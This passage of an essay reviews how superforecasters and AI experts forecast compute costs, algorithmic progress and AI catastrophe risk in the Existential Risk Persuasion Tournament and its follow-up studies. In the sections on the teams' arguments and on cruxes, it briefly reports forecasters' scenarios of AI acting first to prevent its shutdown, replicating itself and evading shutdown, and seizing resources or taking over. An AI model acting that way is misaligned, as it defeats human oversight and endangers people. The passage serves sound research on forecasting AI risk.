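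Somebody may well have spent more than $1 billion on a training run since. In *The price of the frontier*, Dror Poleg charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions. But Epoch can estimate costs for only some models, and companies' budgets have grown. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The quarterly figure includes other uses, such as serving customers, but a single run would need only about a tenth of it to reach $1 billion.

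Cotra got the growth in spending about right. Cotra's path from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025 implied that spending would slightly more than double each year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which would take them past $1 billion by 2027. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, give a slightly faster rate, and the tenfold rise since GPT-4 amounts to a doubling roughly every year. Cotra's starting point was too high, since GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, though Hadshar noted that it could still be right if some unreleased model had cost several times as much. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time applies only from 2025, so it is too early to judge.

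Extending a trend would have produced an accurate forecast only if the forecasters had chosen the right one. Hadshar mentions an influential 2018 post by OpenAI that had the cost of the largest runs doubling every 3.6 months, and later work that put the doubling time at about six months. Starting from GPT-3's $4.6 million in mid-2020, even the slower trend leads to more than $2 billion by the end of 2024. Growth of 2.4 times a year leads to about $240 million, but nobody had published that growth estimate in 2022. The forecasters correctly saw that the old trend had broken, but wrongly concluded that spending would barely grow.

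### Chip prices

The superforecasters did badly on the tournament's question, which was about the retail price of a chip. Epoch's 2023 figure of 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar was six times their median for the end of 2024 and outside their 90% interval. Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10^18 was close to Epoch's, but it dates from August 2022, when the tournament was already under way. Her original figure of 4 × 10^17 was further off than the superforecasters' median.

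Cotra's model, however, uses the amount of training compute a dollar buys after all development costs are counted. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing that by $490 million gives 10^18 FLOP per dollar, about a quarter of Cotra's revised figure and not far above the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17. Servers, networking and energy explain part of the difference from the chip price; *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that they make up between a quarter and two-fifths of development costs. Chips also run well below their theoretical speed during training. The superforecasters' figure was therefore a reasonable input to Cotra's model, although it was a poor answer to the question they had been asked.

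Cotra's forecast that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years has so far proved closer than the superforecasters' 4.1 years. The trend Hadshar used, a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, is a halving every three years. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million, or 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and the improvement from there to Grok 4 implies a halving in a little over two years. Two training runs are slim evidence, and neither estimate bears on the long-run disagreement about a successor to silicon.

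Training runs grow as spending rises and chips get cheaper. The superforecasters' rates for these two trends together imply growth of about 1.3 times a year, and Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 imply about 1.7 times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the actual figure for leading language models at five times a year.

### Algorithmic progress and the verdict on Cotra's model

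Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of given ability by a factor of three each year. The cost halves about every eight months, two and a half times as fast as the superforecasters' 1.6 years and at least three times as fast as Cotra expected. The superforecasters were therefore closer than Cotra, as Hadshar predicted, though their question covered only image classification. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that a broader measure, the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, has been falling faster, by a factor of five to ten a year. But that decline also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

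Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explains Cotra's large error by arguing that the measured pace of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made the easy gains on the image classification that Hernandez and Brown studied, while there was much more room to improve the training of the best language models. If so, Cotra adjusted the rate in the wrong direction, and Hadshar was wrong to think Cotra's argument stronger than Kokotajlo's. Cotra had warned that she had thought about this part of the model least.

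Alexander drew on John Crox's 2025 review of a model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

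Kokotajlo had reached the same date by changing the training requirements distribution and leaving the growth rates alone, while Crox corrected the growth rates. The data on spending, chips and algorithms support Crox's correction but can't test Kokotajlo's, because nobody will know how much computing transformative AI takes until somebody builds it. Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors have held up well, and says that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, one of his readers, David Schneider-Joseph, objected that Cotra estimated how far 2020's algorithms fell short of the brain partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

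Cotra's model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the one Alexander now considers the middle of the range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had attributed the overconfidence to the use of single values instead of ranges for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency.

### Accuracy on other questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the institute's September 2025 study of the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The summary gives no outcomes for the questions on training costs, chip prices and ImageNet, so Epoch's estimates remain the better check on those forecasts. For four tests of AI ability, the summary gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results.

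| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts forecast AI progress clearly better than the superforecasters did, though it still surprised them. Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The results on climate technology help explain why the experts were not more accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had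 expected $4.50 and the domain experts $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the domain experts 0.60 million. In both fields the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions suited these assumptions because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the medians still did not beat extrapolating trends. This improvement supports Hadshar's choice of medians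 over individual forecasts, but a median can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

The underestimates continued after the XPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, many of them from LEAP, a later FRI panel. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who joined the panel and was more bullish than most of its members, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. However, most forecasters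 correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Forecasters in another survey that Epoch AI reviewed did better. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also fairly close on two other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, whereas the XPT's participants were forecasting two or three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released.

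The Forecasting Research Institute also used the XPT data to check whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

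## Why did superforecasters and experts stay apart on AI risk?

Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Part of the gap exists because they expected advanced AI at different dates. Misunderstanding seems to explain little of it. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in how people reason about unprecedented events, though the evidence for that is mostly qualitative. Accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to views on long-run risk, so it can't show which group to trust about AI.

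### The forecasts

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

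The experts' forecast for human extinction caused by AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times for 2100. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the experts' forecast is between five and six times as high, though Hadshar puts the ratio at around four.

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI is more unusual in percentage points than as a ratio. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that domain experts put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure and almost the same ratio as for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement is probably about how vulnerable humanity is to threats in general.

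Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. For 2100, the result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the domain experts. The superforecasters' figure for nuclear war is 2%. The groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

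### The teams' arguments

Much of the written debate nevertheless concerned extinction. Doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that an AI would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Other forecasters listed ways an AI might do it, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, nanobots, attacks on supply chains, and technologies it might invent after improving itself. They added that an AI might need to succeed only once. The doubters' points are good reasons to expect some people to survive, but much weaker reasons to doubt a catastrophe that kills 10% of people.

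Some forecasters thought that AI systems would have no ill intent, or would look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Others described how AI could endanger people without ill intent. A system might act first to stop people from shutting it down, use up what humans need to live while pursuing its reward, or cool the planet to suit itself. Several systems might kill people while fighting each other over resources.

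The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand control to AI. One side expected people to keep AI out of critical systems because the danger would be obvious, while the other expected them to let it in because it would be so much more efficient. The teams were similarly split over alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Optimists noted that the field was growing and that AI could help with the work. Pessimists replied that alignment was advancing more slowly than AI itself, and that developers might get only a few attempts at it if AI progress was sudden.

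### What changes if AGI arrives by 2070?

If the groups disagreed only about when advanced AI will arrive, they should agree once they assume the same date. The postmortem survey allows a rough test of this. The superforecasters who answered it had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% in the tournament, and the AI domain experts had put it at 2%.

| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
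|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| TAI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| TAI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

A ninefold gap for 2100 shrinks to sixfold if AGI arrives and to threefold if TAI does. Measured in percentage points, it grows.

The experts gave a lower risk for TAI, which the survey defined by explosive economic growth, than for AGI. One possible reason, given by a participant in a later study, is that if humanity has survived a year of such growth, powerful AI probably already exists and hasn't killed everyone.

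Hadshar concluded that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their extinction forecast if they assume AGI or TAI. But the tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and the median for domain experts in all fields was 6%. Taken literally, the survey answers imply that AGI would add nothing to either group's total. Respondents probably had AI in mind when they answered, but the wording makes the size of the increase uncertain.

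### Money and reciprocal scores

The superforecasters gave AI high priority despite their low estimates of its risk. Before and after the tournament, participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, and how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggested that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more in total. Another possible reason is that they forecast AI to be about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe but five times as likely to cause extinction.

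Participants who best predicted what others would say, and so had high reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI domain experts on this measure put extinction by 2100 at 0.24% and catastrophe at 3%, compared with 3% and 12% for the whole group. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088% and 1.82%. If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting the future, these results favour the lower estimates.

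They are weak evidence, however. The top fifth of the AI domain experts is only five people, and the superforecasters' better scores may show only that they knew one another well. The pattern within each group also has a simpler explanation. Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. People often guess what others think from their own view, and anyone who does this will score badly if their own forecast is unusually high, even if it is correct.

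### Criticisms of the sample and the debate

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite bonuses for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and ran little risk of being embarrassed by events. In support, the researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

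Critics looked instead at who took part. Effective altruists, who have long worried about AI, were much more common among the experts than among the superforecasters. But the experts' forecasts did not always match the movement's usual numbers. Their forecast for nuclear extinction was more than five times the 0.1% that Toby Ord gave for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, a broader category. Another commenter argued that joining a months-long debate about the end of the world is a stranger choice for an academic than for a superforecaster. The experts who stayed after half had dropped out might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. FRI could test this with a personality questionnaire.

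Published estimates may also have served as anchors. Ord had estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated 5% by 2070, and the Metaculus forecast was 1.9% for extinction by 2100. The experts' 3% falls within this range, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is far below it. This pattern could come from anchoring, or from the experts being convinced by the same arguments as Ord and Carlsmith.

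Estimates can also depend heavily on the format of the question. In an FRI survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. When a commenter raised this, an FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that format had probably affected the tournament less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter objected that even if the effect were 100 times smaller for experts than for the public, it would still change their estimates ten-thousandfold. Another reader suspected that the tiny probabilities given as examples in the odds version had anchored people's answers. Format can explain the gap between superforecasters and experts only if it affected one group more than the other.

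Several participants blamed the debate itself. Time was short because there were so many questions, and one participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem, saw comments and messages decline as the tournament went on. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

Peter McCluskey noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, although FRI says its sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. McCluskey also admitted to being a poor advocate. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where concern about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction,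 and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2* of FRI's report that summer. It later used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the report with the journal version. According to Claude's comparison, some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical inference, had not led to changes. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might be wrong and invited the researchers to respond.

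### The follow-up study

If poor debate was the problem, a better debate should have brought the groups closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Hadshar is the fifth of the study's seven authors. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

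Over eight weeks, participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. They debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which FRI staff moderated. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

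| Group | Initial median | Final median | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups also disagreed widely about a less extreme outcome. The median skeptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. So the disagreement is not mainly about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. The study considered four other explanations.

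At the end of the study, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and its account of the other side's case closely matched what the other side had written. The researchers called this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, though they acknowledged that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise. The evidence is also limited because the study recruited skeptics who had already been through months of debate in the XPT without being persuaded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Familiarity may well matter for people who have never met the arguments, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and the skeptics in the earlier study stayed unworried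 after 80 hours.

**Different expectations for the next few years.** Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's minds. Participants then forecast 33 of them quickly and a few in depth, and said how each outcome would change their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

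The study works through this crux for two participants with the pseudonyms Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the probability of such a finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which the study combined into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The study reports 21.5, about 5% smaller than the initial gap. By either figure, the expected gap shrinks mainly because Yael would become less worried if METR found nothing. If METR did find the abilities, the gap would widen.

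The effect is small partly because a person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. Somebody at 0.1% therefore can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Participants also considered the cruxes one at a time, and several surprises together might move them much further. Events before 2030 could still change the skeptics' minds. The median skeptic thought METR's finding only 1% likely but would have raised their risk estimate tenfold, to 1%, if it happened.

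Other cruxes showed whom each group trusted. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI risk. The most informative for the concerned group was whether prominent alignment researchers would become less worried. If they did, the concerned group's median forecast would have fallen to 6%, and the skeptics' would not have changed. Faster US economic growth would not have changed the median participant's forecast in either group.

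The study found substantial evidence that the groups disagreed because they had different expectations for the long run. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

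The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. This is the closest the groups came to agreement, but the question covered both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes than the others, so it isn't clear which change mattered more. The groups still had a practical disagreement, because the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it across the millennium. Even so, some skeptics called their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no difference for policy between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

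One explanation is that the two groups viewed the world differently. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. It was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. This explanation fits the XPT's finding that people who worried about AI also worried more about other threats. But it rests largely on what participants wrote to one another, and it doesn't show why they had these starting points. The researchers suggested that personality might be one reason, because the skeptics were more punctual and spent longer on each question.

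### Hadshar's reading

In the post on AI risk, Hadshar writes that it "is unclear" what the XPT forecasts tell us about the subject. Readers' conclusions depend on when they already expect advanced AI to arrive and which group they trust, and there was little evidence about either group's accuracy over such long periods. Even an agreed probability wouldn't settle what to do, because a low risk can still deserve more money if current spending is very low, and a high risk may not if nothing can reduce it.

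Hadshar found one point of agreement between the superforecasters and Ord, on the relative sizes of the extinction risks, but the agreement is only partial. Both put the risk from nuclear war at ten or more times the natural risks. Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at five times.

Skilled generalists don't all give low estimates, either. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, provided no catastrophe came first. The superforecasters' 2.13% is for a different event, since an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, but that probably doesn't fully explain a more than tenfold difference. The difference suggests that forecasting skill alone doesn't lead to the superforecasters' view.

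### Has the gap narrowed?

Superforecasters and experts have since moved closer on the timing and importance of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results for April and May 2026 from LEAP, the institute's continuing panel. The superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, though under a different definition. LEAP also asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the difference.

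The evidence on risk is less complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert probability of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. It defines catastrophe much as the XPT did. The 2% figure is almost the same as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%, but LEAP has a different and broader panel, so the similarity doesn't show that experts have adopted the superforecasters' view. FRI's summary gives no separate superforecaster median for this question.

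Superforecasters put a 70% chance on a smaller disaster by 2050, and experts put it at 62%, so the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group. The disaster in question was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. But agreement on smaller disasters need not extend to the largest risks. The participants in the 2023 study also agreed that AI would very probably surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, but their final forecasts of existential catastrophe differed more than 150-fold.
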